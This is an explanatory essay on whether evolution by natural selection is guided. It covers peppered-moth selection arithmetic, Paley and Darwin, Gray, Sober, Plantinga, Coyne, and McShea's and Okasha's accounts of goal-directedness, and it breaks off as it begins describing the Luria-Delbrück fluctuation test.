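# Is Evolution by Natural Selection Guided? Selection by Death Compared with Deliberate Design

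## Natural selection, breeding and design: what each process does

Evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of a population from one generation to the next. Natural selection is one of its causes. It occurs whenever heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave, and the variants that leave more become more common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace developed the idea independently, and the Linnean Society of London heard papers by both men on 1 July 1858. Biologists have used it ever since to explain why living things have parts that suit their lives so well, such as eyes that focus and kidneys that regulate the blood. According to the theory, nobody designed these parts, although they look designed. Some variants left descendants while others left few or none, and over enough generations the accumulated differences produced organs such as the eye.

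### Seven summers of a moth

The peppered moth comes in a pale, speckled form and a nearly black one. The difference comes from alternative versions, or alleles, of a single gene. The allele C makes a moth dark, and c leaves it pale. Each moth inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and a single C is enough to darken it. New alleles arise by mutation, a heritable change in DNA, and the dark allele seems to come from a single mutation. When soot blackened British trees in the nineteenth century, birds had more trouble seeing dark moths than pale ones, and the dark form spread. Since about 1970 the bark has grown cleaner, and pale moths have had the advantage.

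The peppered moth has one generation a year (*The genome sequence of the peppered moth, Biston betularia Linnaeus, 1758*), so yearly counts show how the population changes from one generation to the next. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) gives the share of dark moths in light traps near Cambridge from 2001 to 2007 as 12, 10, 6, 7, 4, 2 and 1 per cent.

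Simple arithmetic reproduces the start of that fall. The fitness of a type is the number of offspring its members can expect to leave, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average. Suppose that a dark moth leaves 8 offspring for every 10 that a pale moth leaves, which is at the upper end of the range of handicaps that Cook and colleagues infer from the decline. With 12 per cent of the moths dark, the average is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 8 = 9.76, and the relative fitness of the dark form is 8 / 9.76, or about 0.82. Next year's share is this year's share times the relative fitness, so 12 per cent becomes 12 × 0.82, or 9.8 per cent. Two more rounds give 8.0 and 6.5 per cent, compared with 6 and 7 in the traps. The calculation assumes that moths always breed true to colour, which changes the result by about a tenth of a percentage point. After that, the dark share in the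 traps fell faster than calculated, to 4, 2 and 1 per cent rather than 5.3, 4.3 and 3.5. Perhaps the handicap was larger in those years, or the samples were noisy. Cook and colleagues had to read the percentages off a graph in a slide presentation, so the last points don't support strong conclusions.

That definition includes the word "expected" because fitness is an average for a type. One dark moth may leave a large brood by luck, but that doesn't make dark moths fitter. Biologists don't all define fitness the same way. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* contrasts models that use the expected absolute number of surviving offspring with models that use only a relative number.

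The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives two versions of the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. In the 1978 version, individuals of a species differ from one another; offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The moths meet all three conditions, and they would not evolve by natural selection if any one were missing. If every moth were pale, the birds could not catch one colour more often than another. If the dark colour were soot that had settled on the wings, birds could eat every dark moth this summer and next summer's moths would be just as sooty. If birds caught both forms at the same rate, there would be fewer moths but the same proportion of dark ones.

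Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's list. Two variants might leave equally many offspring while one of them breeds twice as fast, and the faster one will take over although the third condition fails. The conditions can also hold without the population changing. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, describes a population in which the parents with a given trait that have the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least, while the parents who breed true have small families. Heredity and unequal reproduction are both present on average, but not in the same families. Okasha therefore proposes a stricter condition, that the number of offspring a parent leaves should covary with the character of those offspring. The moths meet this condition too, and Lewontin's list is adequate for ordinary cases.

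### What counts as a death

Natural selection depends on which individuals leave offspring, not only on which ones die. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin wrote that the struggle for existence includes "not only the life of the individual, but success in leaving progeny", and he thought the second was more important. His clearest example is competition between males for mates, where the loser usually survives. A stag without horns may live to a good age but has a poor chance of leaving any young.

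Population geneticists now treat dying before reproducing and surviving without reproducing as equivalent. In the glossary of *Substitution load revisited*, a juvenile that fails to reach maturity has 0 offspring. A moth that a robin eats on its first morning therefore contributes as little to the next generation as a moth that lives its full span without finding a mate. Population geneticists call either outcome a "selective death" when it contributes to a change in allele frequency, and they have long argued over how many such deaths one improvement takes.

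Many deaths leave the proportions of different forms in a population unchanged. Over the summer of 2002 the biologist Michael Majerus, whose experiment Cook and colleagues analysed after he died, set out 706 pale moths and 101 dark ones on branches before dawn. By four hours after sunrise on the day each moth was set out, 162 of the pale and 31 of the dark had disappeared, and he presumed that predators had eaten them. The pale form had the advantage even though it suffered five times as many deaths, because it died at a lower rate, 23 per cent against 31. Had predators taken dark moths at the pale rate, about 23 would have disappeared instead of 31, and the proportions would have stayed the same.

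### Paley's watch and Darwin's pigeons

Before Darwin, the usual explanation for organs well suited to their functions was a designer, and the English clergyman William Paley gave this explanation its best-known form. In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley imagines crossing a heath and finding first a stone and then a watch. For all he knows, the stone might have lain there for ever. The watch has a coiled spring, a chain that carries the spring's motion to a train of wheels, brass in the wheels so that they won't rust, and glass over the face so that the hour can be seen. If the parts had a different shape or order, the watch would not tell the time. Paley concludes that there must have been a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use". He then argues that an eye is the same kind of evidence for a maker as a telescope is.

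In his second chapter, which people tend to forget, Paley imagines that the watch contains lathes and files with which it makes another watch like itself. He argues that this would only increase our admiration for the maker, because the parent watch passed on the arrangement of the parts without working it out. A line of such watches going back forever would leave the arrangement just as unexplained. He is right given his premises, but his watches only make exact copies of themselves. They have reproduction and heredity but no variation, and so no differences in how many copies each watch leaves. A lineage in which small differences arise and some of them spread can start from something much simpler than a watch.

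Darwin had read and enjoyed Paley as a student at Cambridge, and the *Origin* is in large part an answer to him. It begins with the breeding of domestic animals and plants. Radick (2023), in *Origin's Chapter I*, explains that Darwin wanted readers to start from ordinary processes that anyone could check. Breeders had turned the wild rock pigeon into birds so unlike one another that an ornithologist who met them in the wild would have called them separate species. The fantail has thirty or forty tail feathers, where the pigeon family normally has twelve or fourteen. The breeder Sir John Sebright claimed he could produce any given feather in three years, but needed six for head and beak. Breeders chose birds that differed slightly in the right direction, bred from them, and did the same with their young. Darwin wrote that "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up in certain directions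 useful to him".

Wild organisms also vary, and more are produced than can survive, so heritable differences that help will tend to accumulate without a breeder. Darwin chose the name "natural selection" to remind readers of this comparison with breeding. But he believed that domestic animals vary far more than wild ones, which would have left natural selection with too little variation to act on, so he had to argue that changed conditions increase variation in the wild too. Radick notes that biologists abandoned the supposed contrast between domestic and wild variation in the decades around 1900. The analogy is stronger without that contrast.

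The term "natural selection" can mislead, because "selection" suggests a selector. Darwin wrote that natural selection might be said to be "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, but nothing in the process examines variations. The birds that ate peppered moths near Cambridge were looking for food and had no aim of changing how the moths looked.

Engineering is at the opposite extreme from natural selection. According to *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007), an engineer starts with an idea of what a product is meant to achieve, and chooses and arranges materials to fit it. Breeding falls between the two.

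| | Natural selection | Artificial selection | Deliberate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variants come from | Mutation and the reshuffling of existing alleles | The same | The designer thinks them up |
| Who or what chooses | Nobody; variants differ in survival and reproduction | A person picks the parents | The designer |
| Is a goal represented? | No | Yes, though often only a near one | Yes, before building starts |
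| What happens to the rejects | They die or leave fewer offspring | The breeder kills them or keeps them from breeding | Most never get past the drawing; some are scrapped prototypes |

Some breeders work towards a definite ideal. Darwin reports that men in Saxony would put merino sheep on a table and study them as a connoisseur studies a picture, three times at intervals of months, and select only the very best for breeding. But much of the change in domestic animals came about with far less of a plan. Whoever first kept a pigeon with a slightly large tail "never dreamed what the descendants of that pigeon would become", and Darwin calls selection of this sort unconscious. (Radick prefers "un-deliberate", since the breeder consciously chooses animals but does not choose the eventual result.) Two sheep farmers, Buckley and Burgess, each bred from the same original flock for more than fifty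 years without crossing in other stock. Their sheep came to look like different varieties, which neither man had expected or wanted.

Rejects also fare differently under breeding than under natural selection. Nurserymen pull up "rogues", the plants that depart from the standard, and pigeon-keepers eat their inferior birds. But a breeder can also rescue animals that would die in the wild. Darwin repeats a report that more chicks of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons die in the egg than break out of it, so fanciers help them hatch. He points out that without this help, every chick with too weak a beak would die, and a short beak could evolve only slowly, along with either a harder beak in the chick or a thinner shell.

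### Three senses of "guided"

People who ask whether evolution is guided may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

An agent guides a process when it represents the outcome and acts to bring it about. The Saxon sheep-breeders guided the breeding of their flocks in this sense, but they did not control which variations appeared. Darwin wrote that a breeder can act only on variations "first given to him in some slight degree by nature", and that nobody would try to make a fantail before seeing a pigeon with an unusual tail. Breeding thus combines a guiding agent with undirected variation. Philosophers and theologians still dispute whether a god could guide natural selection in this sense.

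Variation is directed when mutations arise more often because they would help the organism. This could happen with no agent involved, and Darwin thought that something close to it did. He found that domestic ducks, which fly less and walk more than wild ducks, had lighter wing bones and heavier leg bones. He thought this was partly because walking had strengthened the ducks' legs and their ducklings had inherited the strengthening. If he had been right, useful variation would have appeared in response to the ducks' way of life, before any selection took place and without anyone intending it. Most biologists dropped the idea around 1900, after August Weismann argued that what happens to a parent's body in its lifetime does not alter the hereditary material it passes on. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* reports that more than 200 species of insects and rodents have evolved resistance to pesticides.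 On the standard account, the resistance mutations arose without regard to the poison, which then killed the animals that lacked them. The result can look the same as if the poison had caused the useful mutations, so it takes an experiment to distinguish directed variation from selection among undirected mutations.

A system is steered when something pushes it back towards an outcome after a disturbance. This requires no foresight. A marble in a bowl, for example, is steered towards the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a biological case in which each of two types reproduces better when it is the rarer one. If a bad winter leaves one type at 70 per cent of the population, its members then reproduce less well than the others, and its share falls until each type makes up 50 per cent and neither has an advantage. The population keeps returning to this mixture, although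 no being intends it and no mutation needs to arise that favours it.

By this measure, selection also steered the moths near Cambridge, towards paleness. If someone had released dark moths there in 2007, birds would have reduced their numbers again. But where selection steers a population depends on its surroundings, which can change for reasons unrelated to the population. When soot covered the bark, selection favoured dark moths, and generations of this left the moths poorly camouflaged once the air cleared.

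## Philosophical arguments over whether evolution is guided

Many religious people accept evolution and think that God guides it, while many biologists teach that nobody does. The two groups can agree about fossils, genes and selection and still disagree about this, so the dispute is at least partly philosophical. A second dispute is over whether natural selection, with no mind behind it, pushes populations towards particular outcomes strongly enough to count as having goals.

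### Gray's streams and Darwin's stones

The botanist Asa Gray was Darwin's chief supporter in the United States, and a Christian. His *Natural Selection Not Inconsistent with Natural Theology*, first published in the Atlantic Monthly in 1860, argued that readers could accept Darwin's theory and still believe in a designer. Because nobody yet knew what caused variation, Gray advised Darwin to assume that something had led it along beneficial lines. He compared evolution to streams running down a sloping plain. Gravity moves the water, as natural selection moves a species. But if the streams formed useful irrigation channels in a pattern that gravity could not explain, we would conclude that someone had laid them out.

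Gray's God therefore guides evolution by directing variation. He doesn't need to interfere with who lives and who dies, because he has already supplied the useful variations.

Darwin replied in 1868, at the end of a book on domestic animals and plants. He imagined a builder who puts up a house with uncut stones from the foot of a cliff, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. The shape of each stone has causes, such as the type of rock or the way the cliff broke, but they have nothing to do with the house. Darwin thought that variations, too, have causes unrelated to any use they later turn out to have.

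Darwin then asked whether God made pigeons' tails vary so that fanciers could produce the fantail, or made dogs vary so that men could breed one to pin down a bull for sport. Few Christians would want to say yes. Variation in wild animals follows the same laws, so if nobody arranged the variation of pigeons and dogs for the breeders' benefit, Darwin saw no reason to think that anybody arranged the variation of wild animals for the animals' benefit. Gray could have answered that God guides variation in wild species but not in pigeons, but he would have needed evidence of the difference.

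Darwin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that guidance doesn't explain why so many variations are harmful or why animals produce far more young than can survive. Selection needs surplus offspring because nobody has sorted the variations in advance. If a guide supplied the right variations, most of the offspring that die would be unnecessary. Darwin had already written to Gray in 1860 that he could not believe a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created wasps whose larvae eat living caterpillars. These objections count against a guide who is kind or avoids waste, but not against one who accepts waste. Darwin also admitted that an all-knowing creator would have foreseen every variation, a problem he considered as insoluble as that of free will and predestination.

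In Darwin's analogy of a house built from stones, no one intends the shapes of the stones, but a builder still deliberately chooses which ones to use. This describes pigeon-breeding fairly, but it is misleading about natural selection, which involves no deliberate choice.

### What biologists mean by an unguided mutation

The best-known modern argument that biology leaves room for something like Gray's God comes from Sober (2011), a philosopher who doesn't believe in guided mutations. In *Evolution without naturalism*, he asked what biologists mean when they call mutations "unguided", and concluded that evolutionary theory is neutral on whether God exists. On his account, biologists are making a claim about proximate causes, the physical events that immediately produce a mutation, such as radiation or a mistake in copying DNA. They are denying directed variation, the idea that these events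 happen in response to the organism's needs. Their claim doesn't cover what, if anything, ultimately causes the radiation and the copying mistakes.

The argument depends on the fact that a statement of probability can be true without being causally complete, meaning that it can leave out some causes of the outcome. For example, a tossed coin can have a one-half chance of landing heads even if the speed and angle at which it leaves the thumb fix the result of every toss. For any given speed and angle, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but averaged over all the speeds and angles that people's thumbs produce, it is one half. Speed and angle are "hidden variables", quantities that affect the outcome but that the statement about one half leaves out.

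Sober applies this distinction to evolution in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *Elliott Sober responds to my challenge* (2012). Sober writes that evolutionary theory is true, but that a person who accepts it can still think hidden variables lie behind the probabilities of mutation. If there may be hidden variables, some of them may be supernatural. He argues only that the theory doesn't rule out supernatural variables, not that anyone should believe in them.

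Suppose, for illustration, that a certain mutation happens once in every 100 million times a gene is copied, and that biologists could watch a trillion copyings. They would expect about 10,000 mutations, give or take 100. If a god had caused one of those, biologists could not detect it by counting. But if he had added a thousand more in the animals that needed them, the excess would be hard to miss, at ten times the ordinary scatter. So Sober's argument defends the possibility of a guide who acts rarely or keeps to the usual frequencies. It gives much less support to Gray, who wanted variation to run along beneficial lines as a general rule. Biologists have been looking for mutations that occur in response to need since the 1940s.

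In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Naturalism, Evolutionary Biology and Theism*, Sober distinguishes religious beliefs that conflict with evolutionary biology from those that don't. Young Earth creationism conflicts with it, but deism, the belief in a God who makes the universe and its laws and then leaves them alone, does not. Neither does belief in a God who has once or twice caused a beneficial mutation, because no experiment could be expected to detect a single act in the distant past. Sober says that he scoffs at the idea of undetectable guided mutations, as many scientists do. His reason is that there is no evidence that they have happened, although nobody has evidence that they haven't.

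Sober also openly gives a political reason for publishing the argument, though this has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. He warns that if defenders of evolution keep agreeing with creationists that the theory is atheistic, an American judge may one day rule that teaching it breaches the state's neutrality on religion.

### Plantinga's guided but random mutations

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, goes further than Sober. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), he understands "random" in much the same way: nothing in the organism or its surroundings produces mutations because they are useful. He concludes that God could have intended and caused a mutation that is random in this sense. In his view, theism conflicts with evolution only if one adds that nobody guides the process, a claim he regards as metaphysics.

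*Is Plantinga a Friend of Evolutionary Science?* (Bergmann, 2013) describes several ways God could cause a mutation that biologists are right to call random. In one, the physical world is deterministic underneath, and God set it up at the Big Bang so that everything, including humans, would follow as planned. In another, no physical cause settles how the quantum events that influence mutation turn out, and God settles each of them, many times a second. In both, God plays the same part in a useful mutation as in everything else that happens, so biologists would find nothing unusual. The drawback is that God then also settles the mutations that cause disease, which raises Darwin's question about the caterpillars again.

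God might instead step in occasionally to cause a mutation that would otherwise have been merely probable. Bergmann separates interventions that fit the expected statistical pattern, which science could never detect, from those that biologists could detect but haven't. As Bergmann reads him, Plantinga holds that God *may* have intervened in one of these ways. Plantinga takes the possibility seriously for religious reasons. He believes that God intended human beings to exist, and he infers that God must have had some way to ensure it. Bergmann compares this with believing in the resurrection of Jesus while accepting that there is no scientific evidence for it.

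Plantinga also doubts that unguided evolution was likely to produce things like the mammalian eye in the time available. The biochemist Michael Behe thinks the evidence shows that some structures, such as the bacterial flagellum (a rotating tail), are hopelessly improbable without help, while Richard Dawkins thinks it shows that an unguided route to the eye is reasonably probable. Plantinga says we can't tell. Bergmann counts this as at most a weak disagreement with the experts. Unlike Plantinga's claim about compatibility, it concerns what the evidence supports, so biologists can reply with evidence about how eyes evolved. Plantinga held a more extreme view in 1991, when he wrote that, given theism and the evidence, God's separate creation of humans and many other kinds was somewhat more probable than common ancestry.

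The philosopher Daniel Dennett has called Plantinga's attempt to leave room for God wishful thinking. That seems right if Dennett means that a belief's compatibility with evolutionary theory is no reason to hold it. Sober's argument shows at most that a theist can accept the theory without contradicting herself, and she would need something else to show that God guided anything.

### Coins, car engines and missing evidence

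After hearing about Sober's talk on God-guided mutations, Coyne asked him whether the compatibility of evolution with a God who rarely acts is a serious philosophical question. He also asked whether the argument doesn't extend to all of science and, if so, whether philosophers should also give talks on whether God influences coin tosses to help his favourite football team.

Sober largely conceded the second point. His argument covers probabilistic theories in general, and he had made the same point about gambling devices in his talk. He set quantum mechanics aside as a possible special case. He sees no need for a paper about God and roulette, though, because religious people don't reject the theory of roulette for fear that it will make them atheists. A reader of Why Evolution Is True then asked whether a point that holds for every scientific theory isn't trivial. It is trivial as a reason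 to believe in a guide, but it still has some use against the claim, made by both atheists and creationists, that biology has proved there is no guide.

Coyne defends the word "unguided" in *What's the problem with unguided evolution?* (2012), on Why Evolution Is True. He argues that guidance could have left evidence, such as lineages moving steadily in one direction regardless of changes in their environments, or mutations tending to be the ones organisms needed. Biologists have found neither. He adds that nobody asks physics teachers to say that atoms only *appear* to decay without a purpose, or that small gods may occasionally ignite the petrol in a car engine. He thinks people treat evolution differently only because it upsets religious believers.

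How much missing evidence counts against a guide depends on how likely that evidence would be if the guide existed. Suppose a guide's work would have had a 90 per cent chance of leaving a detectable excess of useful mutations, and that there would be no excess without a guide. If we start at even odds and a proper search finds no excess, the probability that this guide exists falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent. If the guide would leave no traces, however, we should expect to find nothing whether or not he exists, so the probability stays at 50 per cent, or whatever it was before the search.

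Everyone in this debate could accept that arithmetic and still disagree about the starting probability. Coyne would presumably put the probability of a guide that leaves no trace close to zero, along with that of the small gods in the engine. Plantinga starts much higher, for religious reasons. Neither number comes from biology, which is why Sober tells Coyne that his principle about absent evidence is a philosophical thesis and not a consequence of evolutionary theory. Sober is right, but that doesn't make the thesis a bad one, since most of us treat undetectable causes the way Coyne does in every other part of life.

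Dennett has a different argument, which Sober describes in the same letter after apologising for misreporting it. Dennett thinks that the argument from design was the only remotely plausible argument for God, and that Darwin destroyed it, so belief in God is now irrational. He doesn't claim that evolutionary theory entails atheism. His argument is better than one that tries to derive atheism from the randomness of mutation, but it needs two further premises: that no other argument for God is any good, and that belief in God needs an argument. Plantinga has spent much of his career denying the second.

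### Two words in a teachers' statement

In 1995 the US National Association of Biology Teachers issued a statement describing evolution as "an unsupervised, impersonal, unpredictable and natural process". Some readers took this to imply atheism. Plantinga and Huston Smith, a historian of religion, suggested that the association drop "unsupervised" and "impersonal". According to a 1999 article by Edward Larson and Larry Witham, quoted in Why Evolution Is True, the board rejected the suggestion in the autumn of 1997, but Eugenie Scott, who ran an organisation that campaigns against creationism in schools, persuaded it to reverse the vote. The association's director said that to call evolution unsupervised "is to make a theological statement". Newspapers reported that scientists were giving in to creationists, and a group of biologists protested.

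Scott's reason was that scientists can't control for an all-powerful being in an experiment, so they can't rule one in or out. She had also signed a humanist manifesto that describes humans as the result of unguided evolution, which Coyne found baffling. The two positions don't contradict each other, since Scott treated materialism as a philosophical conclusion. She had written that she leaned towards it herself, but that teachers shouldn't present it as a scientific conclusion.

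Her argument proves too much, however, because it applies equally to chemistry, where an all-powerful being could also have tampered with any result. The problem with "unsupervised" is that it is ambiguous. A teacher might mean that natural selection works without a supervisor, which is the main point of Darwin's theory and belongs in every biology class. The teacher might instead mean that no supervisor exists, which is the claim Sober and Coyne argue about. The board could have kept the first meaning by spelling it out, but it removed both.

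### Guidance without an agent

Some people want evolution to be guided without anyone guiding it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, finds it incredible that life, mind and consciousness were flukes. In the Daily Nous interview, Sober says Nagel reasons that these things had very low probabilities at the start of the universe according to current theory, that remarkable facts can't have low probabilities, and that the theory is therefore false or badly incomplete. Nagel hopes for a new science with teleological laws (laws that favour certain ends), under which earlier events happen because they will help consciousness appear later.

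Sober rejects the premise about remarkable facts. Beethoven was remarkable, but Sober isn't bothered that he was improbable at the Big Bang. Sober also doubts that current science assigns any definite probability to the appearance of life or mind, given how the universe began. The second reply seems stronger than the first, because a sufficiently improbable outcome can be a reason to look for a better theory, as when a player is dealt four aces five times in a row. But Nagel can't argue that the probability of life or mind is too low without an estimate of it.

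Others look for goals in natural selection as we already know it. They often start with two marks of goal-directed behaviour that the philosopher Ernest Nagel adopted from earlier work. The first is persistence, which means that the system returns to its course if something knocks it off. The second is plasticity, which means that the system can reach the same end from many starting points and by different routes. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship has both, since it corrects for currents and can reach the ship from almost any launch point. The human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent, also has both.

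A marble in a bowl also reaches the same end point, the bottom, from wherever you let it go. Nagel thought it absurd to say that a marble has a goal, so he added a requirement meant to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure". It is also hard to see how it could exclude the marble but not torpedoes and kidneys, which obey physical laws too.

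Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, accepts that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and give the marble a very low score. On their "field theory", goal-directed things are persistent and plastic because each one sits inside something larger that directs it, which they call a field, in a looser sense than the physicist's. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field, and it can do so from anywhere in the ocean because the field is everywhere. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in straight lines at night by the light of the Milky Way. When researchers fitted the beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. The beetle's brain matters, but it can't tell which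 way is straight ahead without the stars. The theory also removes the old puzzle of how a goal in the future can affect the present, because the magnetic field acts on the turtle now, even if the beach is weeks away.

McShea applies the same scheme to natural selection, with a lineage in place of the turtle and its ecology in place of the magnetic field. His example is the white-throated rail, a ground-feeding bird that settled Aldabra, an island in the Seychelles, from Madagascar more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, so flight was no longer much use, and it may have carried a risk of being blown out to sea. The birds became flightless, then died out when the sea rose over the island. After Aldabra re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled it and became flightless again. McShea counts this repetition as plasticity. Random variation must often have pulled the birds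 away from flightlessness, and he counts their reaching it anyway as persistence.

The rails show that the same conditions can produce the same result twice. They are less convincing evidence of plasticity, which requires different starting points, because both populations began as the same species on the same island. Flightlessness in unrelated birds on other islands would be better evidence. Persistence is also an inference, since nobody watched the rails drift off course and come back.

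Some surprising things also count as goal-directed under field theory. Errors in copying the coronavirus genome change the RNA letter C into U more often than expected by chance. The proportion of U therefore rises until the damage makes the virus less fit and selection stops the rise. If some of the extra U's were removed, the bias would restore them. McShea calls this goal-directed, although the "goal" is a certain level of errors. He excludes trends that follow from arithmetic alone. For example, a lineage that starts with no limbs can only gain them, but that limit is mathematical rather than physical. He also denies that goals make anything inevitable. Lineages can miss their targets, and he doesn't think mammals or people had to evolve.

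One objection is that McShea's account just renames natural selection. Where a biologist says that selection made the rails flightless, McShea says that an ecological field directed them to flightlessness. McShea accepts this objection, because he intends to restate natural selection in a form that shows what it has in common with turtles and torpedoes. Another objection is that almost anything can be a field. Babcock and McShea reply that almost anything can be a mechanism too, and biologists find that concept useful.

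Both answers are fair, but they leave less at stake. The rails can't support field theory over ordinary Darwinism, because the two predict the same outcome. The restatement will be useful if it leads to something new, most likely in measurement. McShea and a colleague have proposed ways to score how reliably a thing returns to its path after a disturbance. If such a score proved informative for both turtles and lineages, the shared vocabulary would be justified.

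### Teleonomy and the goals of organisms

Most twentieth-century biologists wanted to attribute goals to organisms but not to evolution. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of living things, to separate it from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan. Ernst Mayr defined the term more exactly, calling a process teleonomic if an evolved programme guides it to an endpoint. A salmon's journey to the stream where it hatched is teleonomic because the salmon carries instructions, partly inherited and partly learned, that were in place before the journey began. Evolution has no such programme, so on Mayr's definition it has no goals, although it produces organisms that do.

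Okasha explains that the weak point in Mayr's account is the idea of a programme. Nagel objected that a knee-jerk follows a programme, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Geneticists have since found that genes respond constantly to their surroundings, which makes the genome look less like a set of instructions that directs a process from start to finish. Experiments by the biologist Michael Levin, which Babcock and McShea describe, also pose a problem for Mayr's account. Levin's group cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece. It grew a head at each end, and did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed.

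Okasha suggests replacing the programme with an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. This criterion fits human actions and probably those of some other animals, though he is unsure whether it fits a tadpole turning into a frog. By this criterion natural selection has no goals, because nothing in a population of rails, for example, represents a flightless rail.

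Okasha's other argument, which applies directly to field theory, is that we can't tell from behaviour alone which goal a thing has. Plankton move up and down in the water each day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. Their goal could be constant light, or it could be avoiding predators, which is probably the benefit that made the behaviour spread. Similarly, everything the rails did is consistent with heading for flightlessness, for a body that needs less energy, or for more chicks. Okasha thinks that when we group embryos, salmon and thermostats together as goal-directed, we may only be reporting that they all remind us of a person trying to do something. Psychologists have found that people readily see purposes, even where there aren't any.

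McShea could reply that goals may be vague, and that a turtle still has a goal even though we can describe that goal in more than one way. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to use the word "goal" for something that represents nothing. But Okasha has no reason to deny that selection steered the rails towards flightlessness, as it steered the moths near Cambridge towards paleness.

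### Mother Nature as a chooser

Biologists often talk as if organisms had reasons for what they do. They say that a mother rat kills her malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, and that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they would rather raise the queen's. This isn't literally true of the bees, whose nervous systems are too simple for such preferences, but Okasha defends it as a useful shorthand. He says it works when an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to its own survival and reproduction.

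Sometimes that unity breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that kill all the sperm bearing a Y. These males produce far fewer sperm than normal. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, which gets into all the surviving sperm, not because it benefits the fly. Similarly, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb benefits the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep, and not the ant, so it would be a mistake to explain the climb by asking what the ant is trying to achieve.

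In the second way of talking, Mother Nature is the chooser, who compares the variants and picks the best. Okasha is much more doubtful about this one in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). A chooser should have a consistent preference, and it is hard to find one here. If Mother Nature wanted fertile flies, she would not have picked the sperm-killing chromosome. We could say she wanted that chromosome to make more copies of itself, but adjusting her wishes to fit each outcome explains nothing. Mathematical results show that selection maximises certain quantities, but only under restrictive conditions.

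In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue against Darwinism on the grounds that natural selection has no chooser. Traits come in bundles. Hearts, for example, pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Biologists say that selection favoured hearts for the pumping, but the animals whose hearts pump are the same animals whose hearts thump, so a list of survivors can't tell us which trait selection was "for". A breeder could tell us, because she has one of the traits in mind. Since natural selection has no mind, they argue, only laws of nature specifying which traits are selected could take the breeder's place, and there are no such laws because whether a trait helps depends on circumstances. They conclude that talk of selection *for* a trait has no basis.

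Sober had described an answer in the 1980s, using a child's toy. The toy is a tube of coloured balls with sieves inside, each with smaller holes than the one above. When the tube is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the shaking selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Painting the balls would show this, because a large ball painted green would still stay at the top and a small one painted red would still fall through. The claim that size rather than colour made the difference is about causes, and it doesn't require the toy to have a mind or us to have a general law about which balls reach the bottom.

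The same test works for hearts. An animal whose heart pumped silently would live, but one whose heart thumped without circulating blood would die. The test would also work for peppered moths if someone painted pale ones dark and counted how many of them birds ate. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also answered Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini by pointing to causes. A harder case is the frog that snaps at flies and at small dark moving things, which in its pond may always be the same objects. If no possible experiment could separate the two descriptions, there may be no answer to which one the snapping was selected for. That is a problem for philosophers who hoped that selection would determine what the frog's brain states mean, but not much of a problem for biologists, who can still say that frogs that caught flies ate better and left more young.

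Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini made a claim about what is possible, so argument was enough to answer it. A toy with sieves shows that sorting for a trait doesn't need a mind. Sober's claim about hidden variables is also about what is possible, and no experiment will overturn it. Whether McShea's claim applies to evolution depends on evidence. He says that large trends in evolution would be goal-directed *if* they occurred and were not due to chance, and he admits that biologists have documented only a few. The number of species on Earth has recovered quickly after mass extinctions, which looks like persistence but could be luck. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about one time in eighteen, and a philosopher can't work out from first principles how many recoveries would rule out luck. Argument also can't settle whether useful mutations turn up more often in the organisms that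 need them. If a guide acted regularly in the way that Gray proposed, the pattern of mutations should show evidence of it.

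## Laboratory experiments on whether mutations answer to need

If God led variation along useful lines, as Gray proposed, useful mutations should appear more often in organisms that need them. Bacteria are good subjects for testing this because a small tube holds hundreds of millions of them, they can divide every twenty minutes or so, and an experimenter can create an urgent need by adding something that kills almost all of them.

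### The fluctuation test

When a virus that infects bacteria gets into a cloudy culture of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, the cells die and the liquid clears within hours. It often turns cloudy again because a few bacteria survive and multiply, and their descendants are resistant to the virus. In the 1920s, some bacteriologists thought the virus made these few resistant, while others thought they had mutated before the virus arrived. Retesting the survivors or their offspring could not settle the question, since both would be resistant either way.

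*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) describes a way to distinguish the two hypotheses without seeing a mutation happen. Luria and Delbrück had been trying to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria in a culture, but their results varied widely from day to day. They eventually realised that one of the hypotheses predicted this variation.

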